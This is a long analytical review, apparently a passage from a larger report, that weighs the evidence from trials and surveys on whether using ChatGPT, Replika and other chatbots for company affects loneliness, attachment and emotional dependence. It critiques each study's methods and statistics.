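In their regressions, Fang and colleagues measured daily use in standard deviations, a unit based on how much participants varied. A coefficient of 0.05 would therefore mean a difference of 0.05 points on the questionnaire scale between two people one standard deviation apart in daily use. Someone who misread it as 0.05 points per minute and multiplied by 30 minutes could mistake a slight association for an alarming one.

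The correlation between time spent using ChatGPT and the change in a participant's socialising was −0.217, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. Squaring this gives 0.047, so time spent accounts for just under 5% of the variation in how participants' socialising changed.

If two participants were picked at random, the one who used ChatGPT more would have had the worse change in socialising about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no relationship. This estimate is rough because it assumes both measures followed bell curves, and time spent was heavily skewed. An association of that size could matter for a product with hundreds of millions of users if it were causal, but it would be a poor way to predict what happens to any one of them.

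The smaller results may also be less certain than they look. Fang and colleagues' regression table lists 981 observations but 4,896 residual degrees of freedom. Residual degrees of freedom normally equal the number of observations minus the number of quantities estimated, so the figure should be slightly below 981. It would be exactly 4,896 if the regression used five rows of data per participant, or 4,905 rows, and estimated nine quantities.

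This may be a coincidence or a reporting error. But if the regression did count each participant five times and treated the rows as independent, its estimates would seem more precise than they were, and some differences in the table above might not be significant. The correlation for socialising would still be significant, since 981 people are plenty to distinguish −0.217 from zero.

### Why "heavy use causes loneliness" does not follow

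The trial randomly assigned people a version of ChatGPT and topics to discuss, but they chose how long to use it beyond the minimum. People who chose to spend 20 minutes a day probably differed in other ways from people who stopped after five, and those differences might explain their loneliness.

Phang and colleagues' results show that self-chosen use can be a misleading guide to ChatGPT's effects. In a separate sample of 398,707 conversations, most of their classifiers detected affective cues between three and ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when the trial randomly assigned people to voice or text, the researchers found no clear evidence that voice users showed more affective cues. They attribute the difference to people choosing voice when they want an emotional conversation. People who want company might similarly choose to spend longer with ChatGPT.

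Participants who socialised less at the start used ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), but this alone doesn't explain why heavy users' social lives got worse. People who began with little social contact tended to gain some during the month (a correlation of −0.069 between starting level and change). Together, these two tendencies would have linked heavier use to a slight increase in socialising. Adjusting for starting level leaves the correlation between time spent using ChatGPT and the change in socialising practically unchanged, at −0.22.

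So a sceptic needs a better explanation than "lonely people use chatbots". One could be that something changed in participants' lives during the month, such as a break-up in the second week, which a questionnaire at the start can't detect.

Suppose 1,000 people each begin a trial with a loneliness score of 2.2 out of 4, and ChatGPT has no effect on any of them. During the month, 100 of them lose a partner or a close friend, and their loneliness rises to 3.0. Forty of these 100 start using ChatGPT heavily to fill their empty evenings. Of the other 900, whose loneliness stays at 2.2, only 90 become heavy users.

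At the end there are 130 heavy users. Their average loneliness is (40 × 3.0 + 90 × 2.2) / 130, or 2.45. The 870 lighter users average (60 × 3.0 + 810 × 2.2) / 870, or 2.26. Heavy users are 0.19 points lonelier on average, although the chatbot made nobody lonelier. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would not change this gap, since everyone started with the same score.

The example is invented, and heavier use could instead be causing the loneliness. Someone might stay in to talk to ChatGPT, see friends less and become lonelier. Loneliness and heavier use could also reinforce each other in the same person. The trial can't separate these possibilities. Assigning some people to five minutes a day and others to 30 would be a much better test, if most of them complied.

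The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so the average fall in loneliness is hard to interpret. ChatGPT may have helped, but people might have felt less lonely anyway because the season changed or because they enjoyed taking part in a study. Phang and colleagues say they would add a group without a chatbot if they ran the trial again. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had a comparison group play word games instead and found no significant effect of a companion chatbot on loneliness.

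### How allowing for time spent can distort a fair comparison

Because participants chose how long to use ChatGPT, the comparisons between groups, which should have been the trial's strength, are also harder to interpret. The researchers adjusted for time spent when they compared voice with text and one kind of task with another, but the group people were in partly affected how much time they spent. Among the heaviest tenth of users, the most common group was the one with the engaging voice and no assigned prompts.

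In a hypothetical trial, 100 people use ChatGPT with text and 100 use it with the engaging voice. Half of each group are isolated, with a loneliness score of 2.6, and half are sociable, with a score of 2.0. Neither version affects loneliness, so the text and voice groups both average 2.3. With text, the isolated people use ChatGPT for ten minutes a day and the sociable people for five. The engaging voice is more fun, so everyone who has it uses it for ten minutes a day.

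Among people who spent ten minutes, the text users are all isolated and have an average loneliness score of 2.6, while the voice users are a mixture of isolated and less isolated people and average 2.3. Voice appears to reduce loneliness by 0.3 points, but only because adjusting for time means comparing the whole voice group with the loneliest half of the text group.

The published result has the same direction, with voice users less lonely than text users after adjustment for time spent. That doesn't prove that the adjustment created the difference, and voice may have helped. But the safest way to compare the groups would be to look at how everyone in each group fared, without adjusting for time spent.

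### Personal conversation, practical conversation and preference for AI

Fang and colleagues likened the personal prompts to the way people use a companion chatbot, and the non-personal prompts to the way they use a general-purpose assistant. Surprisingly, given this comparison, heavy users with non-personal prompts were more dependent than those with no prompts. Personal prompts were associated with lower dependence.

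If this held up, it would suggest that assistants can foster dependence through ordinary practical help. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to budget, what to cook and how to word each email could plausibly come to feel unable to manage without it. Replika's users described a different route to dependence, in which they felt responsible for a companion that seemed needy.

But this result is weak evidence, because participants chose for themselves whether to become heavy users. Someone who receives a daily prompt about saving money and still spends far longer with ChatGPT than the study requires may be unusual to begin with. The prompt also covered only part of a heavy user's time. Someone who spent five minutes on budgeting and another 25 minutes talking about a divorce would still count as a heavy user in the non-personal group. Among participants without prompts, heavier users devoted more of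 their conversations to small talk, so their extra time was often social. Heavy use in the non-personal group was therefore not necessarily for practical tasks.

Another measure from the same trial, whether participants preferred people or AI for support, points in the opposite direction. After personal conversations, preference for human support fell by 10.3% and preference for AI support rose by 11.6%. After non-personal conversations, both barely changed. Shi and colleagues published these results in 2026 to help argue that people come to use chatbots for support incidentally, while using them for something else.

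This is better evidence about the effect of the tasks, because the study assigned prompts at random and the comparison doesn't depend on how long anyone chose to talk. The non-personal group also used ChatGPT every day and received the same questionnaires over the month, which helps rule out the passage of time and chatbot use in general as explanations. The large number of people who didn't finish is still a problem, but the most natural reading is that discussing personal matters with ChatGPT made people more willing to discuss them with an AI and less inclined to discuss them with other people.

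However, people can come to prefer talking to AI without becoming emotionally dependent on it. Someone who has spent a month discussing memories and worries with ChatGPT has had practice at it, and may have reasonably concluded that it is good at listening. Such a mild shift would barely change their answers to the strongly worded dependence questions, which may be why personal conversation was associated with both lower dependence and a greater preference for AI in the same trial. A stated preference also doesn't show that anyone stopped confiding in friends.

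The study also differed from companion app use in several ways. Every participant used ChatGPT, and researchers told many of them what to talk about. Nobody chose an AI boyfriend or girlfriend for the study, paid for a closer relationship or had years of shared history to lose. The personal prompts covered topics people discuss with companions, but ChatGPT didn't play a character who said it missed them. The preference result is therefore better evidence about assistants than about Replika. A few weeks of personal conversation with a general-purpose product seem to have been enough to change where people wanted to turn for support.

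## Does talking to a chatbot for company make people lonelier?

The OpenAI–MIT trial left this question open because all the participants used ChatGPT and chose how long to spend on it. Other researchers have since compared chatbots with word games, journaling and texting a stranger. They assigned people at random, so their results are much better evidence of cause than a survey, but the longest of these experiments lasted six weeks. The studies that followed people for about a year only observed what people chose to do, so loneliness may have led people to use chatbots rather than the other way around.

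### Relief straight after a conversation

People tend to feel less lonely just after talking to a companion chatbot. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues, 2024) found that talking to one helped about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. Summarizing this work in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) adds that it also helped more than journaling or talking to a task-based AI assistant. People underestimated how much better they would feel.

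The team also had people use an AI companion over a week. Throughout the week, their loneliness fell after they used it, but the relief didn't build up from one session to the next. The relief seemed to come mainly from feeling heard, rather than from how well the chatbot conversed.

These measurements capture mood minutes after a pleasant conversation, so they don't show whether someone who feels better every evening is any less lonely the next morning.

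### Trials that lasted two to six weeks

To test for lasting effects, Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play New York Times word games, such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants uploaded time-stamped screenshots as proof, and took part 6.6 days a week on average. The 155 who finished, 78 with Replika and 77 with the games, filled in a 20-item loneliness questionnaire four times. The groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness, or in social health, a broader measure that covers friendships, family and belonging.

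This is evidence only against large effects. With groups of this size, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, which would be a large effect for ten minutes a day. Replika could have made people somewhat more or less lonely without the researchers detecting it.

The groups did differ on one of the five outcomes, though this may be due to chance. After a week, the Replika group scored 1.95 on a five-point scale of wanting company, support or someone to talk to, against 1.46 for the word-game players. The gap was similar after two weeks but had gone by day 21. The higher score could reflect a healthy desire for human contact or an unmet need for it, which is close to loneliness.

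Four weeks after the trial, 14 of the 65 Replika users who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept using it, compared with 40 of the 65 word-game players. So being paid to use a companion app for three weeks doesn't make most people dependent on it. People who choose to download Replika are probably more susceptible.

In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) studied 296 students in their first semester of university. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a bot called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry every day. The team had used principles from relationship science to make Sam consistently supportive. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than keeping the journal did, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger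 beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026).

De Freitas objects that the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, and that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations. The first objection is a good one, because a new acquaintance on the same campus could become a friend, so the students may have benefited from more than the texting. But neither objection fully explains why daily conversation with a supportive chatbot did no more to reduce loneliness than writing one sentence in a journal.

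De Freitas describes another trial in which the chatbot had a better result. College students given a wellness-oriented companion chatbot for six weeks became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students who received nothing.

The trials may disagree because they used different comparison groups. The chatbot appeared to help when compared with no activity, but made no detectable difference to loneliness when compared with another daily activity, such as writing a journal or playing word games. Those activities also give people a daily task and the feeling of taking part in something, while students who receive nothing know they are receiving nothing. This suggests that some of the benefit in the six-week trial came from having something to do each day, though the trials also differed in their chatbots and participants.

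These chatbots were all companions of some kind, but a five-week experiment by Chandra and colleagues (2025), summarised by Guingrich and Graziano, mostly used general-purpose assistants. For at least ten minutes a day, 89 people talked about personal matters to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or Pi, a chatbot marketed for friendly conversation. Another 60 used AI and the internet as they normally would. The first group became more attached to their chatbot but not more dependent on it, and came to like spending time with other people more. The study was small, and the comparison group could use chatbots too, but its results give no sign that five weeks of personal conversation with an assistant makes people less interested in human company.

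### Making the same model friendlier

A trial that compares a whole product with a word game can't show which feature of the product matters. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied a single feature: how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with the user. The team, mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, used Meta's general-purpose model Llama-3.1-70B.

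A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a *steering vector*, a direction in those numbers that corresponds to relationship-seeking: humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and increasingly personal disclosures. They then added a multiple of it while the model was writing:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's internal state, v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. The model was warmest and most personal at λ = 1, behaved as usual at 0, and was cold and formal at −1. Steering is harder for a participant to override than a written instruction to be friendly.

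The researchers asked each of 2,028 British adults, a representative sample, to talk to one of five versions of a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or British politics, and to use a model with or without memory of earlier conversations.

The researchers combined loneliness and social connection into a single score. People who used relationship-seeking versions scored 0.04 standard deviations better than people who used relationship-avoiding ones (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10). Unlike Guingrich and Graziano's trial, this one was large enough to make even a small harm from friendliness unlikely over a month. Memory made no difference to loneliness either, which weakens the objection about Sam.

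However, this compares one chatbot with another, so it would miss any increase in loneliness that was the same for every version. Kirk and colleagues therefore recruited another 1,506 people, who talked to the model once and came back a month later. After adjusting for starting scores, emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) was about the same in people who had emotional conversations for a month as in those who had a single conversation, with a difference of 0.01 standard deviations.

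People who spent the month discussing politics did better than those who had talked to the model once. The published estimate of this difference is 0.09, which is hard to reconcile with its confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.25, because an estimate should normally lie near the middle of its interval. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people between the two studies. In the main trial, where they randomised topics, emotional conversations led to slightly worse emotional health than political ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people who discussed their feelings missed out on a benefit rather than coming to harm.

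Friendliness had much clearer effects on how people felt about the chatbot. On 100-point scales, the relationship-seeking versions added 6.0 points to people's sadness when conversations ended, 10.3 to their sense of being understood and 5.8 to their intention to seek AI companionship in future. Because people were randomly assigned to versions, loneliness beforehand can't explain these differences. The effects peaked at about λ = 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off.

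People also grew less keen on the friendlier versions, rating them 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session but only 4 points more in the twentieth. In an earlier experiment, summarised by Guingrich and Graziano, Croes and Antheunis (2021) found a similar decline among 118 people who talked to the chatbot Mitsuku seven times in three weeks.

Some participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern to addiction, in which people can go on wanting something that they like less and less. When they sorted participants by whether their wanting and liking rose or fell, 23% showed the pattern. Ordinary fluctuations would put some people in that group anyway, so the figure isn't an estimate of how many became dependent. The difference between the randomised groups is better evidence. About one more person showed the pattern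 for every 23 who got a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, and one more for every 11 if they also discussed emotional topics instead of politics.

Even then, the measure of wanting was how sad people felt when conversations ended. That sadness rose mostly in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose daily access. Feeling sad about losing access is evidence of attachment rather than emotional dependence.

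### A year of ordinary use

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, tried to establish whether loneliness or the use of chatbots for companionship comes first. They surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. They asked about people's ordinary use of chatbots and didn't assign anyone a product.

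The answer depended on the measure of loneliness. With a single question about emotional isolation, increases in social chatbot use predicted increases in loneliness. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict feeling less connected.

Chatbots may affect how isolated people feel without affecting their underlying relationships, or the broader measure may change too slowly for any harm to show within a year. The result for the single question may also be a fluke, since the analyses were exploratory. Folk and Dunn urge caution about strong conclusions, though The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reported that the answer to whether chatbots make people less lonely was "a pretty clear no".

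The Star reported that the researchers also tracked major life events, such as break-ups and moves, to keep them from distorting the results. This improves on the OpenAI–MIT trial, which couldn't rule out that a break-up had caused both the loneliness and the heavy use. A list of events will still miss slower changes, such as a friendship cooling or depression setting in. Folk told 404 Media that he wouldn't call the pattern a "spiral", because other changes in people's lives could be both making them lonelier and leading them to chatbots.

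Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Living with AI Companions* that sustained use of Character.AI for company lowers well-being because people spend less time with others in person. They surveyed 1,182 adult users, 439 of whom answered again about a year later.

In their model, people whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intense spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person, and each standard deviation less of in-person time was associated with well-being about 0.14 standard deviations lower. Multiplying these gives the estimated effect of chatbot use on well-being through lost human contact, a drop of about 0.02 standard deviations. Even if this effect is causal, it is tiny for the average user, though a few people could lose most of their social life without changing the average much.

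Although the surveys were a year apart, they also cannot show whether anyone's in-person contact fell, because the researchers asked about it only in the second survey, together with current chatbot use and current well-being. Some users might have lost touch with friends for another reason and then turned to Character.AI, and their answers would look the same as if chatbot use had reduced their contact. How intensely people had used chatbots a year earlier had no significant direct association with their later well-being (−0.03) once the researchers adjusted for current use.

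More than 60% of the original users didn't return, mostly because they had left the recruitment service. Heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return, so heavy users who were doing well are the most likely to be missing. Zhang and colleagues apply a standard correction based on each person's estimated chance of returning, but acknowledge that it can't remove all such bias.

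The average could also hide differences between users. An earlier study from the same Stanford laboratory found lower well-being among users with limited social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). Guingrich and Graziano found no sign that Replika affected the social lives of vulnerable participants more than those of others, but only 31 people in their Replika group counted as vulnerable.

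### How short-term relief could lead to long-term harm

Suppose a man usually scores 50 out of 100 for loneliness. Every evening he talks to a chatbot, which lowers his score by 8 points for an hour or two. He sees his friends a little less because of these chats, and his usual score rises by one point a month. After a year it is 62. Talking to the chatbot still lowers it by 8 points, but only to 54, so he is lonelier after a chat than he used to be without one.

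Suppose a man feels less lonely after each conversation with a chatbot, but his usual loneliness score rises steadily by 12 points over a year. Researchers who question him before and after each conversation will conclude that the chatbot helps every time. If they question him only at the start and end of the year, they will find him 12 points lonelier. A three-week trial would find a rise of about 0.7 points, too small to distinguish from his ordinary ups and downs. So immediate relief, null results in short trials and harm after a year could all be true of the same person. But the relief and the null results would look almost the same if his usual score never rose, so they aren't evidence of long-term harm.

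Whether loneliness rises depends largely on what the chatbot replaces. A person who chats with it instead of phoning a friend misses that conversation, but may lose nothing by chatting instead of watching television. A person can also miss a chance to feel less lonely without becoming lonelier. The students who talked to Sam were no worse off than those who kept a journal, but they didn't get the improvement that came from texting another student.

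A relationship with a chatbot can also be satisfying and have little to do with how lonely someone is overall. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) analysed survey answers from 467 people who used AI socially. People with a closer bond to the AI got more of a sense of care and belonging from the relationship, but closeness was only weakly related to loneliness. Because people were surveyed only once, the results can't show whether the AI had changed anything. Chatbots might also affect how people experience each other. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on this, one of which lasted three weeks.

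To test the example properly, researchers would have to assign people at random, follow them for around a year, and record their in-person contact from the start. They would also have to measure loneliness both just after conversations and at times when people hadn't been using the chatbot. Giving lonely people a chatbot for a year to see whether it harms them would be hard to justify. It might be better to recruit people who already talk to chatbots for company and pay a random half to stop. If the chatbot had been displacing friends, those who stopped should start seeing people more often and become less lonely than those who carried on.

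The first weeks of such a trial could be misleading, because people who give up a companion may be miserable for a while whatever its long-term effect, as many Replika users were when Luka changed the app in 2023. The trial would also need about 1,570 people in each group at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, or fewer if the researchers adjust for starting scores.

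### Does the type of product matter?

| Study | Product | Comparison | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues | Companion chatbots | A person, YouTube and other activities | One session; one week | Less lonely after use, with no build-up |
| Wellness trial described by De Freitas | Wellness companion | No activity | Six weeks | Less lonely |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Companion app (Replika) | Word games | 21 days | No significant difference in loneliness |
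| Zhang and colleagues | Companion app (Character.AI) | None; observational | About a year | Heavier use went with lower well-being |
| Fang and colleagues | Assistant (ChatGPT) | Other versions and tasks | Four weeks | Heavier users were lonelier; cause unclear |
| Chandra and colleagues | Mostly assistants | Usual use of AI | Five weeks | More attached, not more dependent |
| Kirk and colleagues | Purpose-built versions of a general model | Colder versions | Four weeks | More attached, no difference in loneliness and connection |
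| Li and colleagues | Purpose-built bot (Sam) | A fellow student; a journal | Two weeks | Only texting a student reduced loneliness |
| Folk and Dunn | Whatever chatbots people used | None; observational | One year | Depended on the measure of loneliness |

None of these studies randomly assigned people to either a companion app or a general-purpose assistant and then followed their loneliness for weeks. Comparing rows in the table can't isolate the effect of the product, because the studies also differ in comparison group and length of use. Replika did no better than word games and Sam did no better than a journal, but the table includes no similar trial comparing ChatGPT with a non-AI activity.

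In the most direct comparison, an AI companion relieved loneliness more than a task-based assistant did, though the finding covers only immediate relief. ChatGPT may be closer to the companion in that experiment than to the assistant, because it isn't limited to tasks and usually replies sympathetically to someone who says they are lonely.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the risks they describe may extend to general-purpose chatbots, because people who didn't come to Character.AI mainly for company could still end up using it for that. This is plausible, but everyone in their sample had chosen a site built around characters.

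Kirk and colleagues' trial is more informative about assistants, because they treated relationship-seeking as a matter of degree. They scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median 2025 model scored the equivalent of λ = 0.28, between the unaltered Llama and the version that people became most attached to. If their results carry over to commercial products, making a typical assistant somewhat more like a companion would make users more attached to it, but wouldn't make them measurably lonelier within a month.

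## Do people become attached to assistants as they do to companions?

The people in Kirk and colleagues' trial couldn't choose their chatbot, but in ordinary life anyone who wants a companion can download one. On average, regular ChatGPT users are much less attached to ChatGPT than regular Replika users are to Replika. A small minority of ChatGPT users do become deeply attached, though, and ChatGPT has so many users that this minority could be more than a million people.

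### Heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika

In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) asked 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users the same questions. They recruited people through Prolific, a service that finds research participants, and through Facebook, Reddit and Discord groups for users of each chatbot. Everyone had used their chatbot for at least a month and for more than three hours a week.

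Participants ranked 16 possible roles for the chatbot by importance. The most important role scored 16 and the least important scored 1, so the midpoint was 8.5.

| Role | Average rank, ChatGPT users | Average rank, Replika users |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 14.21 | 10.03 |
| Tool | 14.03 | 7.78 |
| Advisor | 12.90 | 10.59 |
| Teammate | 9.91 | 9.31 |
| Therapist | 8.13 | 10.12 |
| Friend | 7.21 | 13.02 |
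| Family member | 4.68 | 8.31 |
| Partner | 2.73 | 10.03 |

Replika users ranked friend first, while ChatGPT users ranked it eleventh and put partner last, below pet. Both groups ranked advisor high, second for Replika and third for ChatGPT. These rankings show what people mainly use a chatbot for, but not how strongly they feel about it. Someone who works with ChatGPT all day and also thinks of it as a close friend might still rank friend below assistant, tool, advisor and tutor.

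Participants also rated their feelings directly. Love for the chatbot averaged 6.61 among Replika users and 2.44 among ChatGPT users. Affective trust, which includes willingness to admit one's worst mistakes to the chatbot, averaged 5.74 and 4.03. Both gaps exceed one standard deviation, which is large for this kind of survey. The two groups trusted their chatbots' competence about equally (4.56 and 4.49), so Replika users weren't simply giving higher scores to everything.

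It is less clear that Replika causes the stronger feelings. Manoli and colleagues think its avatar and expressions of emotion encourage these feelings, which is plausible. But Replika's users were also more likely to believe that some AI is already sentient (27.7%, compared with 8.9% of ChatGPT users). Using Replika may have persuaded them, or people who already believed this may have been more likely to choose Replika.

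Mental health might also affect who chooses which product. Replika users reported more depression than ChatGPT users (4.30 against 3.09), more loneliness (4.26 against 3.31) and more anxiety (5.30 against 4.42). Only the difference in depression was still statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Replika's heavy users may well be lonelier than ChatGPT's, though, so Manoli and colleagues' description of the groups' mental health as broadly comparable is too strong for loneliness. The loneliness gap was 0.30 standard deviations, and a survey with about 100 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.4 standard deviations.

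Recruiting only heavy users also limits what the comparison can show. People who use Replika for three hours a week are mostly there for company, while people who use ChatGPT that much could be spending all of it on spreadsheets. The gap might be much smaller among people who spend three hours a week discussing their personal lives with either chatbot.

The survey also left out people who tried either product and gave up, so it can't show how likely a new user is to become attached. It would compare the same two groups of heavy users if one in ten new Replika users and one in two new ChatGPT users became heavy users, or if those proportions were reversed.

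Finally, averages can hide a few very attached people. The ChatGPT users' answers about love had a standard deviation of about 2.9, larger than their average of 2.44. Since the scale can't go below zero, some of them must have given much higher answers than the rest. The survey didn't measure emotional dependence, meaning distress at losing the chatbot, so it doesn't show whether these people depended on ChatGPT or were just very fond of it.

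### Confiding in ChatGPT and working with Replika

Manoli and colleagues also interviewed 15 Replika users and 15 ChatGPT users for 45 to 90 minutes each. Fourteen of the Replika users mainly wanted company, and 13 of the ChatGPT users mainly wanted help with tasks. But about half of the Replika users also used it for practical things such as writing or language practice, and about a third of the ChatGPT users confided in it.

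One 37-year-old man first asked ChatGPT for medical information after doctors diagnosed his son with a chronic condition, and came to treat it as someone he could turn to for emotional support. A 23-year-old engineering student who felt isolated in a new city used it "like a counselor". He doubted that it was alive, but said deleting the app would feel like "killing it".

That reluctance resembles the sense of obligation that Laestadius and colleagues found among Replika users. One of the Replika users in the interviews backed up her companion's chats at least once a month because she felt responsible for its memories. The student's remark suggests that people can feel protective of a chatbot even if it never claims to be lonely, though he is one person and his feeling was milder. Many of the ChatGPT users resisted emotional involvement, some because they feared becoming dependent.

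Both groups liked that their chatbot was always available and never lost patience. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) examines Reddit discussions about seeking support from general-purpose models and points to similar attractions: constant availability, anonymity, a lack of judgement and no fear of being a burden. A chatbot can offer all of these without being designed as a companion.

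### Whether people stumble into emotional support

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that people usually come to chatbots for emotional support by accident. The man who first asked about his son's illness is a good example. Or someone asks for help with a tense email and starts complaining about the colleague who will receive it. The chatbot replies sympathetically, so the user says more. The paper compares this to a friendship at work, which begins with a shared task and becomes personal later.

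They also argue that emotional support from AI is path-dependent, meaning that earlier choices make some later choices more likely. A good experience persuades users that AI is better at giving support than they had thought. The next time they are upset, they are more likely to open the chatbot and less likely to ring a friend, who might be busy or unsympathetic. Each good experience would strengthen the habit.

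Shi and colleagues draw partly on *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025), which studied r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community of more than 27,000 members for people in relationships with chatbots. The study used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to label the community's 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025.

Only 16.7% of the posts, or about 250, described how a relationship began. In about 61% of those, the user had not been looking for one (10.2% of all posts, compared with 6.5% in which the user had).

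This supports the theory less than it seems to. The paper's overview says that all of the accidental relationships grew out of practical tasks, but its detailed breakdown attributes only 6.6% of posts to productivity, with most of the others starting from entertainment or curiosity. Relationships that began with a task were therefore about as common as those people had deliberately sought, at roughly 100 posts each. This is decent evidence that people sometimes form relationships by accident while doing a practical task, but not that accidental relationships usually begin that way.

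Members also have a reason to describe their relationships as accidental, because people who expect mockery will prefer a story about unexpected love to one about searching for an AI partner. Pataranutaporn and colleagues note that newcomers repeatedly stress that they weren't looking for an AI companion, and often add that they aren't lonely. These accounts may be true. The labels are also uncertain, because a second model, GPT-5-nano, agreed only moderately with the first when the researchers had it repeat the labelling.

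Even accurate labels would describe posts rather than people. *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) used several language models to label 5,504 posts from eight AI companion communities on Reddit. Only 45% were about the writer's own relationship with a bot, although the search terms favoured words about relationships and attachment. Many posts in these communities are about chatbots in general, so the share of posts that mention an experience is a poor estimate of the share of members who have had it.

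The same caution applies to figures from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, where 36.7% of posts mentioned an OpenAI product as the user's partner, compared with 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika. These figures don't show that ChatGPT users are more likely to fall in love with their chatbot, because Replika users are more likely to post in Replika's own forum.

ChatGPT also has far more users. It had more than 400 million weekly users in early 2025, while Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite 20 million users for Character.AI in March 2024. By these figures, ChatGPT had at least 20 times as many users as Character.AI but only 14 times as many mentions. The dates and definitions differ too much to tell which product's users are more likely to end up on the forum, but ChatGPT's size alone could explain its lead in mentions.

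The OpenAI–MIT trial is a better test of the theory because its topics were randomly assigned. If practical conversations often turned into emotional support, and that support changed people's preferences, the group assigned non-personal topics should have come to prefer AI support more, but its preferences barely changed. Among people who could talk about anything, preference for human support fell by 5.4% and preference for AI support rose by 9.5%. Some of them presumably chose to talk about their lives. So it seems easy to start confiding in an assistant, but a month of short practical conversations doesn't seem to be enough to make most people do it.

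"Stumbling" can also mean two different things. The engineering student was already lonely when he turned to ChatGPT for emotional support. He stumbled into it in the sense that he used a chatbot he already had and hadn't gone looking for a companion app. The imaginary email writer didn't want support until the chatbot offered it. Most of the evidence is counts of how many people use assistants for emotional support, which don't distinguish between these two cases.

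### Turning an assistant into a companion

Once they are attached, some people deliberately reshape the assistant. Members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI write custom instructions, correct replies that sound too sterile, and have the chatbot describe its style so that they can paste the description back in when its manner changes. One user had the chatbot pick random values for its mood, health and hunger before they talked, so that it would be slightly different each time. These users have made ChatGPT much more like Replika, although OpenAI didn't market it as a companion.

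*A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) reports interviews with ten women who had built or modified their own companions on general-purpose models, adding features such as external memory or timers that activate the model when the user is away. Nine called their chatbot a romantic partner. Six had never programmed before. The women understood how their systems worked but still felt that the chatbot was making its own choices. The researchers chose them because they had built companions, so the interviews don't show how many other people do the same.

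Feng and colleagues also compared the code of four open-source companions with that of four open-source assistants. Both kinds had mechanisms for remembering the user, waking up at intervals and sending messages first. An assistant might use them to pick up an unfinished task. A companion was more likely to record its guesses about the relationship, write about how it had spent its time while the user was away, or send a message just to keep in touch. Since the mechanisms were much the same, it was the instructions that made a system a companion or an assistant. Commercial companions and assistants could differ more.

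### How many people this involves

Published estimates of emotional use range from a quarter of users to a few hundredths of a percent of messages. Much of the variation comes from differences in what is counted. The lowest figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which also explains how the company looks for unhealthy attachment.

| Figure | What it counts | Basis |
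|---|---|---|
| About 25% | AI users in the US who have turned to AI for emotional support | People's answers in a national survey, cited by Shi and colleagues |
| About 20% | ChatGPT users who treat it as a social and emotional companion | Earlier studies, cited by Manoli and colleagues |
| About 3% | Interactions with ChatGPT and Claude that involve emotional support | Reports on the platforms' use, cited by Shi and colleagues |
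| 0.15% | ChatGPT users in a given week who may have heightened emotional attachment | OpenAI's analysis of conversations |
| 0.03% | ChatGPT messages that may indicate such attachment | OpenAI's analysis of conversations |

The first two figures depend on people's memory and honesty, and the OpenAI figures depend on a detection system that outsiders can't check against the conversations.

The share of conversations that are emotional does not show how many people are having them. Suppose 100 people each have 20 conversations with a chatbot in a week, and 3% of the 2,000 conversations are emotional. Those 60 conversations could come from 60 people who each had one bad day, or from three people who talked about nothing else all week, which would be much more worrying. Phang and colleagues found that emotional use was heavily concentrated among a few of the heavy voice users they studied, so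 the true pattern probably lies somewhere between the two.

The results also depend on the sample. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite an analysis of one million ChatGPT logs in which sexual role-play was the second most common use. This could be consistent with the 3% figure, because role-play doesn't necessarily count as emotional support, and the second most common of many uses can still be a small share of the total. People whose conversations are collected for research may also be unusual.

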